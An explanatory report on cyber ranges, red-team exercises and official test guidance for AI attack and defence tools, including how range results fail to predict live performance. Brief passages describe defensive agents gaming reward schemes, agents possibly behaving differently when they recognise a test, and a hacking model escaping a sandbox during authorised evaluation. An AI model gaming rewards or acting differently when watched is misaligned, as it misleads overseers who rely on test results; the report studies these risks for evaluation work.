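# Cyber ranges and red-team exercises as a path from laboratory to live use of AI systems, and what they fail to predict

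## What cyber ranges and red-team exercises are, and how AI systems pass through them

A cyber range is an isolated, instrumented network of real or virtual machines on which people can run attacks and defences without harming anyone outside it. Armed forces, companies and universities use ranges to train staff, rehearse operations and test products. AI systems that attack or defend networks have recently started running on ranges too, and for some of them the range is now the step between the laboratory and operational use. Developers and officials then have to decide how well a good result on the range predicts performance on a live network, which nobody can pause or restart.

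Cyber ranges are used mainly because testing on live networks can be dangerous. A briefing on the US military's National Cyber Range, in the files of the National Academies, the American advisory body on science, first lists tests that "cannot or should not occur" on open operational networks because the consequences could be catastrophic. It also gives more practical reasons. Staff can try advanced techniques in isolation, reproduce networks quickly and at different scales, and restore everything to a saved state to repeat a complicated test. Repetition is important for testing AI because the same system may act differently on the next run.

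### What a range consists of

Most of a range is ordinary computing. Servers run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into many virtual machines, each with a real operating system and real programs. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) explains how networks are built in Crate, the range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Staff specify the network they want in a special language, and scripts then create the machines, configure the Windows domain, make up user accounts from lists of names and install the software. Staff can save a snapshot of the network and return to it at any time. Routers and firewalls, often virtual too, divide the network into parts, so an intruder who takes over one office computer cannot automatically see all the others.

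A cyber range surrounds its machines with an imitation of the outside world. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards institute, mentions simulated internet traffic, web pages, browsers and email. Inside the network, user emulation (scripts or agents that imitate ordinary users) ensures that the attacker's traffic is not the only traffic. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes an American National Guard exercise that ran on about 1,500 virtual machines, with around 200 for each of four defending teams. Only a dozen or so of each team's machines were servers, network devices or emulated industrial controllers. The rest were Windows 7 and Windows 10 workstations with user emulation. The builders left a few vulnerabilities on every machine to give the attackers a starting point.

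People with hacking tools or an automated program carry out the attacks. Lore, an automated attacker on Crate, follows a profile that can make it, for instance, more likely to scan the network. Sensors and logs record what everyone did, and scoring compares that record with the attackers' or defenders' goals. Orchestration software builds and coordinates all these parts. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO, 2022) puts orchestration first in its list of range functions.

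A cyber range is larger than a capture-the-flag challenge, a format that many AI evaluations have borrowed from hacking competitions. In these challenges, the player breaks into a vulnerable server and finds a hidden string, the flag. Ghanem's talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) describes the usual set-up as a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated packages of software) on a flat network, where each can see all the others. His team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models for the British government, wanted its ranges to include Windows as well as Linux, firewalls between machines and working defensive monitoring. They also wanted to score effects that can't be checked by matching a string, such as whether the agent extracted data or changed what a controller was doing.

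### From simulator to live network

People use "simulation", "emulation" and "range" loosely. What separates them is how much of the environment is real.

| Environment | What is real | What is imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The decision-making of the AI system | Everything else; a program keeps track of machines as entries such as "clean" or "infected" |
| Emulation | Operating systems, software, network protocols | The hardware and usually the people |
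| Cyber range | The same, plus attack and defence tools and often human attackers and defenders | Ordinary users, the organisation, the internet |
| Cyber arena | The same, plus staff in other roles and sometimes physical equipment | The internet, most users, the organisations and their business |
| Live network | Everything, including the damage | Nothing, unless a red team stands in for criminals |

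Simulators and emulation suit different jobs, and a project may need both. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) describes a program that responds to intrusions in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes, in this case water tanks. Training it takes too many attack episodes to run on a working plant, and each episode would mean attacking the plant. The researchers therefore built an emulation out of containers and recorded what its intrusion detection system reported. They used those measurements to model statistically what a defender would observe at each stage of an attack, as the simulator required. The simulator then produced training episodes quickly, and the researchers used the emulation again to evaluate the finished strategies under more realistic conditions, although its water tanks were also containers.

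The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) uses the term "reality gap" for what a simulator loses by simplifying. Emulation narrows the gap, but it runs more slowly and needs far more computing power for a network of the same size. Fidelity is how closely each part of an environment matches its operational counterpart, and it can be high in one part of a cyber range and very low in another.

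The arena is the newest of these ideas, and *Comprehensive cyber arena* (Karjalainen and Kokkonen, 2020) presented it as the next generation of range. An arena joins several environments and adds a simulated internet, organisations with their staff and infrastructure, and sometimes physical hardware. Cashman and colleagues think the extra people are useful when an AI tool is being tested, because leaders, buyers, lawyers and safety staff can watch it work and fail. However, there is no clear line between an arena and a large range, and many facilities that would qualify as arenas are not called that.

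### Where ranges came from, and the main kinds

Cashman and colleagues credit the first ranges to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA developed the National Cyber Range between about 2009 and 2012 and transferred it to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center in October 2012, according to *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* by Tamburello (2016), who was then the range's deputy director. However, Crate has hosted tests and exercises since 2008, so DARPA's range was probably not the first.

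The American range was used to test technology from the start. *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012), an article from the time of the handover, gives its purpose as validating cyber technologies quickly and affordably on copies of military and commercial networks. The range now spans several sites and is also used for workforce training and mission rehearsal, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex*. Most other ranges were developed mainly for training people. Ghanem thinks this is probably the largest market for ranges, and that as a result a training range often exists to demonstrate a single vulnerability, with little to confuse the player about what to try next. AISI therefore builds its own ranges.

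The best-known training platform of the US military is the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE). It goes back to the 2016 defence authorisation act, and the U.S. Army budget document *Cyberspace Operations Forces and Force Support* says it is meant to give cyber forces a standard way to train and access to existing ranges. Before PCTE, according to *New contract will enable faster capability insertion for military cyber training* in the trade publication DefenseScoop, cyber troops had no central place to practise like the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin. Now they can log on through a web portal from anywhere, alone or as a team, to train or rehearse a mission. In July 2026 more than 600 people from over 20 nations used PCTE for Cyber Flag, US Cyber Command's yearly multinational exercise, and spent nearly three weeks hunting intruders on fictional networks.

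NATO's exercises use a range in Tallinn called Cyber Range 14 (CR14). *Cyber Estonia*, from the US European Command (EUCOM), reports that more than 10 million euros has been spent on range capabilities in Estonia and that CR14 supports two large exercises, Cyber Coalition and Locked Shields. Locked Shields brought together over 4,000 defenders from 41 nations in 2026, according to its organiser, the CCDCOE, in *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). For Cyber Coalition 2025, the exercise control staff worked at CR14 while more than 1,300 specialists joined remotely, according to NATO's communications agency, NCIA (2025).

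Commercial ranges now cater to AI developers. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, which the company hosts and manages, in which an AI model attacks an imitation corporate network. AISI has thanked the firm for designing and building ranges that its research relies on. Each scenario has a known path to completion, which makes scoring possible but is not something a real intruder gets.

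The most ambitious facility for OT is probably the Muscatatuck Urban Training Complex, a derelict American town with working utilities. It is called Cybertropolis when the military connects it to PCTE. Participants can then reach its infrastructure in person or over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile networks. The site includes a real water treatment plant, so an attack there can move actual water, which an attack on software containers cannot do.

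### Red, blue and white teams

Exercises on a range divide people into colour-coded teams. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and the white team runs and judges the exercise. The U.S. Army's *Sword 26 cyber defenders train to secure critical infrastructure in Estonia* (2026) describes a small example of the first two from May 2026. Members of the Estonian Defence Forces played red and tried to break into simulated power and rail networks at CR14, working from several places in the city. American soldiers played blue. They searched the network for suspicious activity and tried to close vulnerabilities before the Estonians could use them.

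White teams get less attention. *Cyber Forge forces train to hunt malicious actors* (Milord, 2019), an Army report on an early PCTE event, mentions a "white cell" member in a photo caption. But white teams need a lot of people. The National Guard exercise that Cashman and colleagues describe had more than 300 participants. Its four blue teams had 25 to 30 members each, and the red team was about as big as one of them or slightly bigger, which leaves roughly half of the participants as evaluators and support staff. These staff can find out from the red team what it did and when, and that knowledge distinguishes an exercise from a real intrusion.

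AI companies use "red teaming" differently, to mean trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden outputs, usually by writing prompts. This requires no network or defenders. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still be bad at protecting a hospital's computers, or do well in a network exercise and still give malware instructions to anyone who asks. Ghanem finds the term so overloaded that his team avoids it. They use "task-based probing" for when an expert works with a model on a hard cyber task to see what it takes to solve it, which tests the model's ability more than whether it refuses harmful requests.

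### The parts AI plays on a range

An AI system may be tested on a range or in an exercise as a defensive tool. The evaluation on Crate, for example, tested agents for incident response, the work of containing an intrusion and cleaning up after it. Such a system's success depends on both how much of the attack it stops and how much of the network still works afterwards, since disconnecting every computer would stop the intruder but also leave the office unable to work.

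AI may also play the attacker, either as the system under test or as part of an exercise for human defenders. AISI puts agents on its ranges to learn how far they can get. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers of Cyber Flag in 2026 used AI to play the scenario's fictional enemy more convincingly. The exercise trained the human defenders, and the AI was part of the simulated environment, much like the scripts that imitate office workers. Success in that role is fairly weak evidence of how the same AI would perform against a network its operators had never seen.

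The third role is assistant to a human team. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes American soldiers who used Google's Gemini in an exercise to organise technical data and to speed up work on risk management and defence plans. Soldiers reviewed everything it produced. A test of an assistant has to compare the team's performance with and without the tool, because the tool does nothing on its own that anyone could score.

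### The ladder from simulator to routine use

AI tools tend to move from a simulator to an emulated range, then to an exercise with people, a supervised trial on a live network, and finally routine operation. As a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals wants an AI tool to sort alarms in its security operations centre (SOC), the staff and tools that watch an organisation's network for attacks and respond to them. Detection software there raises thousands of alarms a day, nearly all of them harmless. The AI tool is meant to move the worrying ones to the top and, eventually, to close the rest without human approval.

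The AI system starts in a simulator, where a program generates millions of alarms, each labeled with the right answer. Testing there is inexpensive and can't break anything. The developers find out whether their method learns at all, and they discard the versions that don't. They haven't learned anything about hospitals yet, because the simulator contains only the patterns they put into it.

On the emulated range, the tool has to read logs from actual Windows machines, with missing fields and clocks that are out of sync. The developers run a ransomware attack, restore the machines from a snapshot, run the same attack without the tool, and compare the results. This shows them whether the tool works with the other equipment and keeps up with the flow of data. The false alarms still come from scripted users, who behave much more regularly than nurses on a night shift.

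The next stage, the exercise, adds people. The hospitals' own analysts sit at the screens while a red team attacks. It now matters whether the analysts ever look at the alarms the tool ranked low, and whether the red team notices the tool and starts feeding it decoys. Even with better equipment, the exercise would still be artificial, because it lasts a few days and everybody knows an attack is coming.

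In the supervised trial, the tool reads the hospitals' live alarms, but an analyst still makes every decision. The tool now encounters conditions the scripts left out, such as the old scanner with its peculiar traffic, the contractor who logs in at three in the morning, and weeks without an attack. The developers also no longer know which alarms are attacks, as they did on the range, where they or the red team had launched them. If both the tool and the analyst miss an attack on the live network, it does not appear in the results, which makes the tool's record look better than it should. A red team with permission to attack the live network can give the developers some known attacks to check the results against, but only those the team thinks to try.

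In routine operation, the tool closes alarms by itself, within limits, and people check a sample. Over time, software updates change the logs, attackers change their methods, and analysts may stop double-checking the tool's work. Some AI tools already do related work every day. An officer in the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* says that NimbusAI, an AI layer on the Army's main platform for defensive data, has moved soldiers from searching through data for a threat to assessing one already on the screen.

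The order is more a habit than a rule, although military systems also face formal test requirements, and organisations can move through it quickly. US Army Cyber Command set up a small group, Task Force Lexington, in April 2026 to build AI agents for cyber jobs. The same month, Axios reported in *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) that the command also planned to pilot new AI tools in its own test lab, perhaps for 30 to 90 days, before formal procurement. By August, about four months after the task force was founded, 17 agentic elements were searching the Defense Department's network every day, with humans still answerable for all the risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). In a later DefenseScoop article, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the commander, Lt. Gen.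 Christopher Eubank, said the task force trains the agents, runs them in a sandbox, lets them into the Army's part of the network with people checking their work, and loosens the restrictions as they improve. He said in October that none had strayed so far, but neither DefenseScoop article gives test scores to check that against.

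## What official test guidance requires before an AI system is fielded

American military systems go through two kinds of official testing before use. Developmental testing helps the builders improve a system. Operational testing comes later and checks whether typical users can do their mission with it under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has AI guidance for both. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), in force since 9 December 2024, covers operational testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) appeared two months later. The manual carries more weight, because manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre.

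Neither document covers much of the AI on today's cyber ranges. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore apply to an alarm-sorting tool trained on labelled alarms, but not to an agent built on a large language model or a defender trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The guidebook describes these kinds of AI but leaves fuller advice on testing them to later editions.

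The Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. By March 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had also issued a manual on developmental testing for cyber (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

### What testers have to show, and to whom

Testers measure a system at selected points and assume that it behaves similarly in between. This usually works for an aircraft, because its performance changes smoothly within known limits and physics predicts the exceptions, such as speeds near Mach 1. No comparable theory predicts where a machine learning system will fail. A slight change in the input can change the output completely, and failures can occur anywhere in the normal operating range. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense therefore asks testers to measure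 average and worst-case performance separately. A standard statistical test plan can measure the average, but for the worst case the department recommends red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose the next test. Cyber ranges suit this well because staff can restore a snapshot and change one step of the attack.

Testers also have to check what the developers were trying to maximise. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are paid for catching attacks. They train it to catch attacks, and it raises so many false alarms that it may become unusable. The hospitals' alarm tool could have the same problem. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

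The guidebook ties the evidence to the decisions that a large programme goes through:

| Decision | What testers should be able to report about the AI |
|---|---|
| Whether to pursue a new system (Materiel Development Decision) | Whether enough suitable data exist, which approaches are feasible, and what might make them hard to validate |
| Whether to mature the technology, develop the system and start limited production (Milestones A, B and C) | Whether the test plans, facilities and simulations are adequate, what the tests have found, and which risks remain |
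| Whether the system is ready for operational testing | Any unexpected behaviour, where it occurred and why, and whether operators can notice and stop it |
| Whether to produce at full rate | Whether the system meets its requirements, and how the programme will keep testing it as data and threats change |
| Whether to field it | Compliance with the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and plans for monitoring |

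For the largest programmes, the under secretary for acquisition makes the main decisions, and the under secretary for research and engineering advises on whether the developmental test plans are sufficient. Software can take a shorter route, with decisions about each release, and smaller programmes do not need every assessment at every point. It's unclear whether the review in the last row applies to a cyber tool, because the guidebook introduces it as a safeguard for autonomous weapons but later calls it mandatory for all AI programmes.

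Between these decisions, the developers integrate the model in steps. They might start with a digital simulation, then move to a mix of simulation and real hardware, then a prototype, and finally a version close to the production one. If a late problem traces back to the model, they may have to prepare the data, train and test again. The department expects this rework to conflict with the desire to continue developing the rest of the system.

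A separate organisation, the operational test agency, then runs operational testing. The manual requires the programme manager to give it access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The agency's main protection against an overly favourable result is a test dataset that the developers never see. This dataset shares no items with the data used in development, represents operational conditions, and includes unfamiliar examples and possibly erroneous inputs. On a cyber range, the equivalent would be a network and attacks the developers have not seen. Testers then evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its users. They also have to attack the AI itself, for instance by poisoning its data or crafting inputs to evade it. For systems on the Pentagon's oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve any exception to these rules.

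### Trust, and testing after fielding

The guidebook summarises test frameworks from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), one of which lists 13 human factors to check. One factor is trust, which should be calibrated, meaning that operators rely on the system about as much as its performance deserves. CDAO wants testers to measure this across operational conditions, find out whether operators know the system's limits, and assess training with ordinary personnel instead of engineers or "golden" crews. CDAO admits that no off-the-shelf measurements exist for two of the 13 factors, the AI's explanations and its unexpected emergent behaviour.

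The manual is less exact about trust. It has testers evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected, which testers could observe on a range. But it also has them evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", which isn't the same as calibrated trust, because analysts could be entirely confident in a tool that misses half the attacks.

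The Department of Defense points out in its guidebook that tests cover too few situations for a good outcome to mean much on its own, so testers also need to know whether the people and the AI reached it for valid reasons. An analyst who isolates the right computer only because the tool ranked it first gets the same score as one who checked the logs, but wouldn't be much use when the tool is wrong.

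Both documents extend testing past fielding. CDAO recommends introducing a system in phases, perhaps with limited functions or selected users, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. The manual requires the programme manager to define criteria for further testing after fielding, and it calls for test organisations to support automatic alerts and rollback to earlier versions. The guidebook adds that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, so testers should consider re-evaluating the operators as well. An AI programme therefore has to keep paying for a test team for years after fielding, when a conventional programme could run its team down.

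### Combining cheap tests with expensive ones

No programme can afford to run every test at the highest level of realism, so its evidence will come from a mix of simulators, ranges and live trials. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, propose treating all of it as one "body of evidence". They recognise that this is difficult in practice because contractors, developmental testers and operational testers belong to different organisations with different aims, and much of the data is either company property or too sensitive for the government to share.

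Their example is a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video, follows them and plots them on a map. The method has five steps:

1. The developers summarise their test data in a form they can share. In the example, a heatmap shows that most missed or wrong detections occur near the edges of the picture.
2. Everyone records how realistic each test was. The researchers used the same video at its original quality and with two kinds of blur, and they flew a drone with a low-resolution camera as well as a better one.
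3. They work out how the tests relate to each other, meaning how much two environments differ and how much that difference changes performance.
4. They combine tests that allowed different amounts of insight into the AI. One model in the example had training data that the team knew completely. Another had learned from a public collection too large for them to inspect.
5. They merge everything into an estimate of how the system will perform in operation.

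The fifth step is the hardest, and Seif and colleagues do not work out how to do it. They mention Bayesian methods, which update a probability as evidence arrives, and similar work in materials design that would need to be adapted. They give no formula, and they make no estimate for the drone system.

The simplest calculation of this kind is a standard statistical correction. Suppose the developers of the hospital tool run 1,000 attacks in a simulator, and the tool catches 80% of them. They then repeat 40 of those attacks, chosen at random, on a range. The tool missed 4 of the 40 in the simulator, and on the range it misses the same 4 and another 6. Its catch rate on the 40 attacks is therefore 15 percentage points lower on the range, and the combined estimate is 80 − 15 = 65%. The range tests alone would have given an estimate of 75%, because the 40 attacks happened to be easier than average.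 With only 40 range tests, the combined estimate is still uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

The correction adds little unless the tool's results in the simulator and on the range tend to agree from one attack to the next. The 65% estimate is for the range, not the hospitals. To produce an estimate for the hospitals, the developers would need at least a few results from the live network, which a red team could supply. No such calculation can account for attacks that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

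### What official reviewers say the ranges lack

Two official reviews suggest that military ranges are not well prepared to supply such evidence. The National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021) called the challenges of testing AI unresolved, and most of its complaints were about data. James Amato, a senior Army test official, told the reviewers that the ranges lacked the infrastructure to move test data at the scale and speed required. Joshua Marcuse of Google recalled an Army facility where people struggled to keep track of paper copies of results. These comments are five years old and covered military ranges in general, but poor data handling probably hurts AI programmes more than most others, because they need far more test data.

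The National Academies think simulation won't remove the need for ranges. It can also delay a programme, as it did with the F-35 fighter, whose simulated test environment arrived late and held up both the operational tests and the decision on full production. Emulation is also preferable to a simulator, according to the guidebook, because testers risk missing important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended operating system and processors.

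*Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) in fiscal 2025, is more specific about cyber. It says that to test its cyber operators' tools, the Pentagon needs ranges with both harmless and malicious traffic and the means to generate scenarios. It also calls for more investment in networks that resemble real targets, stand-ins for threats, and imitation opposing forces. These needs aren't specific to AI, but testers can learn very little about an AI tool's false alarms on a range that lacks realistic harmless traffic.

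DOT&E also reported that the department needs more trained cyber red teams and that its cyber testers need more expertise in AI-based attack and defence. Measuring the performance and risk of AI systems takes specialists in software integration and data analysis. Yet the office mentioned "recent T&E workforce reductions" and planned to study which skills the department now lacked. A smaller workforce will probably struggle to carry out the repeated testing that the manual requires over a system's whole life.

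### Staged access to models that can hack

AI companies have also begun to release their most capable hacking models in stages, but for a different reason. Military testers mainly ask whether a system works well enough for its users, while companies must also consider how a model could help criminals.

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

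OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the company worried that its training data had included the material. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of the operating system. OpenAI does not mention a range with active defenders among this evidence.

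OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to give advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other defences against misuse, such as safety classifiers, have to deal with the rest. Separate monitoring can stop a task if Astra itself starts to do something unauthorised.

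OpenAI's phased release and monitoring resemble CDAO's advice, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the evaluation and made the decision itself, although it also used outside red-teamers. The Pentagon's manual assigns operational testing to a separate agency with its own data. An easy range makes a defensive tool look better than it is, but when a company is deciding whether to release a model, the dangerous error is a test so hard or narrow that the model looks less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

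### Whether any document says how well a range must predict

None of these documents sets a figure for how closely range results must match those in operation; they mostly call for realism. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and an "operationally representative environment" in cybersecurity tests, and lists what that environment may include, such as a help desk. The list is useful to people building a range, but a range that includes everything on it could still produce misleading results.

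The manual's examples of ways to judge a test include a measure of how well the test data represent the operational environment, but it sets no minimum. The guidebook goes furthest, asking programmes whether they have used suitable statistics to compare a simulation's predictions with the real system's performance. However, it is only advice and sets no pass mark. When the department wrote it, there were no published procedures for validating machine-learning models and generally no measures of whether data match the operating environment, so programmes would have to rely on expert judgement. The National Academies recommended reducing uncertainty "to an acceptable level" but did not define that level.

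A single figure for every system would probably be a mistake, because the harm an error can do differs so much between systems, but each programme could set its own. The National Academies describe a long-standing practice in weapons testing in which engineers predict a result with a simulation, run the test and compare the two. The developers of the hospital tool could use their range in the same way. Before the supervised trial, they would record the share of the red team's attacks they expect the tool to catch and the number of false alarms they expect each day. Afterwards, they would publish these predictions with the actual results. Neither the manual nor the guidebook requires this before fielding.

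Even a good record of such predictions would have limits. The Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that validation methods cannot show that a simulation is reliable in conditions where there are no live results and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. An attack technique that nobody has used before would create those conditions.

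## What fidelity means and when a test result carries over

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the theory of psychological testing, in which validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test itself. A cyber range result can therefore support some conclusions and not others. Suppose the hospitals' alarm tool catches 38 of 40 attacks on a range. Its developers can conclude that it copes with real Windows logs, but not that it will catch 95% of the attacks on a hospital. The difference between the performance people infer from a test and the system's performance in operation is called a validity gap. If people expect the tool to catch 95% of attacks on a hospital and it catches only 60%, the gap is 35 percentage points.

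### Four kinds of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. One threat to validity is leaving out part of that ability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for AI attackers, covers breaking in through a web application and what the intruder does next, and acknowledges that it omits other kinds of attack. An attack that starts with a deceptive email takes skills the benchmark doesn't test, so a model with a low score could still be dangerous. Another threat is a score that depends on something other than the ability. Range builders plant vulnerabilities, and an agent that has learned what these look like may do well without being able to find the accidental ones in a real network.

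Internal validity concerns cause and effect, for instance whether one agent beat another because it was better or because it faced an easier attacker. Ranges are good for testing this because staff can change one thing at a time between runs. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports 134 episodes on Crate, about 30 for each type of agent. The episodes varied in whether there were simulated users, which of two profiles the attacker followed, and which servers were present. The agent with the best average score chose to wait 94% of the time. This kept the penalty for its defensive actions low, although in some episodes the attacker got into the part of the network with the users' computers. The agent's strategy probably caused its lead, but if the episodes were spread evenly, each agent had only seven or eight for each combination of attacker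 profile and presence or absence of users. An organisation that fears one serious intrusion more than a hundred needless interruptions might also rank the agents differently.

A result has external validity if it also holds for networks, attackers and systems that were not in the test. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers faced active AI defenders, but all the attackers ran on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers also warn that using only two scenarios per tier limits how far the findings generalise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as information about one specific configuration. That advice is meant for experiments with human participants, but it applies equally well to ranges.

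Ecological validity usually means that a test resembles real life. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers seldom explain what they mean by the term, and they recommend naming the particular context of interest instead. A cyber range can be realistic only for a particular network, such as that of a hospital with old scanners and night shifts.

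The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term, used it more narrowly to mean how strongly a cue correlates with what it indicates. His definition is useful for ranges. On a range, a login at three in the morning might nearly always be the red team, while at the hospital it is usually the contractor. A tool that learned this cue on the range would misjudge these logins at the hospital, even if every machine on the range were an exact copy of one there.

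### Why a more realistic range may not predict better

Researchers who study training simulators distinguish physical, functional and psychological fidelity. *Interprofessional simulation as an enhancement of psychological fidelity* defines physical fidelity as how closely the simulator resembles the real thing, and functional fidelity as whether it responds as the real thing would. *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* defines psychological fidelity as how far trainees accept the simulation as real. On a cyber range, physical fidelity might mean using the same server models as the hospital. Functional fidelity would mean that when an agent disconnects a server, the programs that depend on it stop working. Psychological fidelity would mean that the analysts treat an alarm as they would at work. Something similar might apply to an AI agent, if it can recognise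 a test and behaves differently in one.

A simulation can behave like the real thing without looking like it. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of chicken breasts, which doctors use to practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. A chicken breast looks nothing like a patient, but it behaves suitably under ultrasound. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends that health educators drop the word "fidelity", speak instead of physical resemblance and "functional task alignment", and focus more on the latter.

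Extra realism has brought little benefit in medical training. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared expensive, realistic simulators with simple ones. Both helped, but the realistic ones were only 1% to 2% better on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage. More recent research largely agrees. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a meta-analysis, found that virtual-reality training improved surgical skill scores by 0.89 standard deviations over conventional teaching and simple box trainers by 0.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* reports immediate gains from realistic simulators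 but uncertain evidence that training on them carries over better to clinical practice.

All of this is about how much people learn, though, and a crude simulator that teaches well could still be a poor test. Research on driving simulators is closer to the problem with ranges, because it compares performance in the simulator with performance on the road. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, covers 44 such comparisons. In about half of them the simulator had either absolute validity (it gave the same numbers as the road) or relative validity (effects went in the same direction and had a similar size). A third of the studies produced results that were not valid in either sense, and the simulators' fidelity did not explain the difference in any straightforward way. Relative validity may be enough for some decisions, such as choosing between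 two alarm tools, where developers need the range to rank the tools correctly even if it overstates how well both perform.

In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy found that two driving simulators agreed with each other much more than either agreed with a road test. Thirty experienced drivers drove in a full-size car surrounded by screens, in a desktop simulator, and on real roads, where an expert assessor recorded their faults. Their overall scores in the two simulators had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation with faults on the road was only 0.11 for the full-size simulator and 0.05 for the desktop one. With so few drivers, the true correlation with road faults could still be about 0.4, and the assessor looked at things the simulators did not measure, such as the use of mirrors. Both simulators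 ran the same software, which probably helps explain why they agreed. Two cyber ranges built from the same scripts could likewise agree with each other and both be wrong about a live network.

Physical fidelity does not improve prediction by itself, because the copied feature may not affect the result. If the hospitals want to know about false alarms, a realistic simulation of a night shift will help more than exact copies of their servers.

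### The two parts of the sim-to-real gap

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, try to identify which features matter for defensive agents trained by reinforcement learning. They draw on a November 2025 workshop with 25 experts from universities, industry and government. They divide the gap between a training environment and a real network into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap.

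The virtualisation gap is the difference between an imitation network and the real one, including its users and attackers. An agent trained on simplified machines may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. An agent trained against predictable attackers learns a brittle defence, and one trained without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks in ways that also prevent people from working.

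The modelling gap comes from how developers turn network defence into a task for the agent, so it would remain even on a perfect copy of the network. Some environments give the agent "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines, that no real monitoring tool could produce. A short menu of actions like "scan" and "restore" also leaves out most of what a human operator can type.

Time is harder to reproduce. In many environments the attacker, users and defender take turns, whereas on a real network they all act at once and restoring a machine takes time. Training episodes also end with a reset, but an intruder may sit in a real network for months or years before doing anything.

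The last part is the reward. Hicks and colleagues give an example in which an agent loses 2 points when a machine is compromised, loses 1 for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for each step in which it does nothing. At those rates, 20 steps of doing nothing offset one compromised machine, whether it is a spare laptop or the server that holds patient records. An agent can therefore earn a high score without defending anything important.

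Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, isolated the effect of what an agent observes by writing the same 11 events, five of them malicious, in three log formats. A simple rule-based agent detected all five malicious events in every format. But in the third format, which puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, it traced only three of the five to the right program or machine. An otherwise identical agent that joined the rows traced all five. In an additional run, Claude Opus 4.8 detected all five malicious events in the first two formats but only one in the third. This was a small synthetic test without a live network, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that an agent can detect every malicious event and still lack the information it needs to respond safely.

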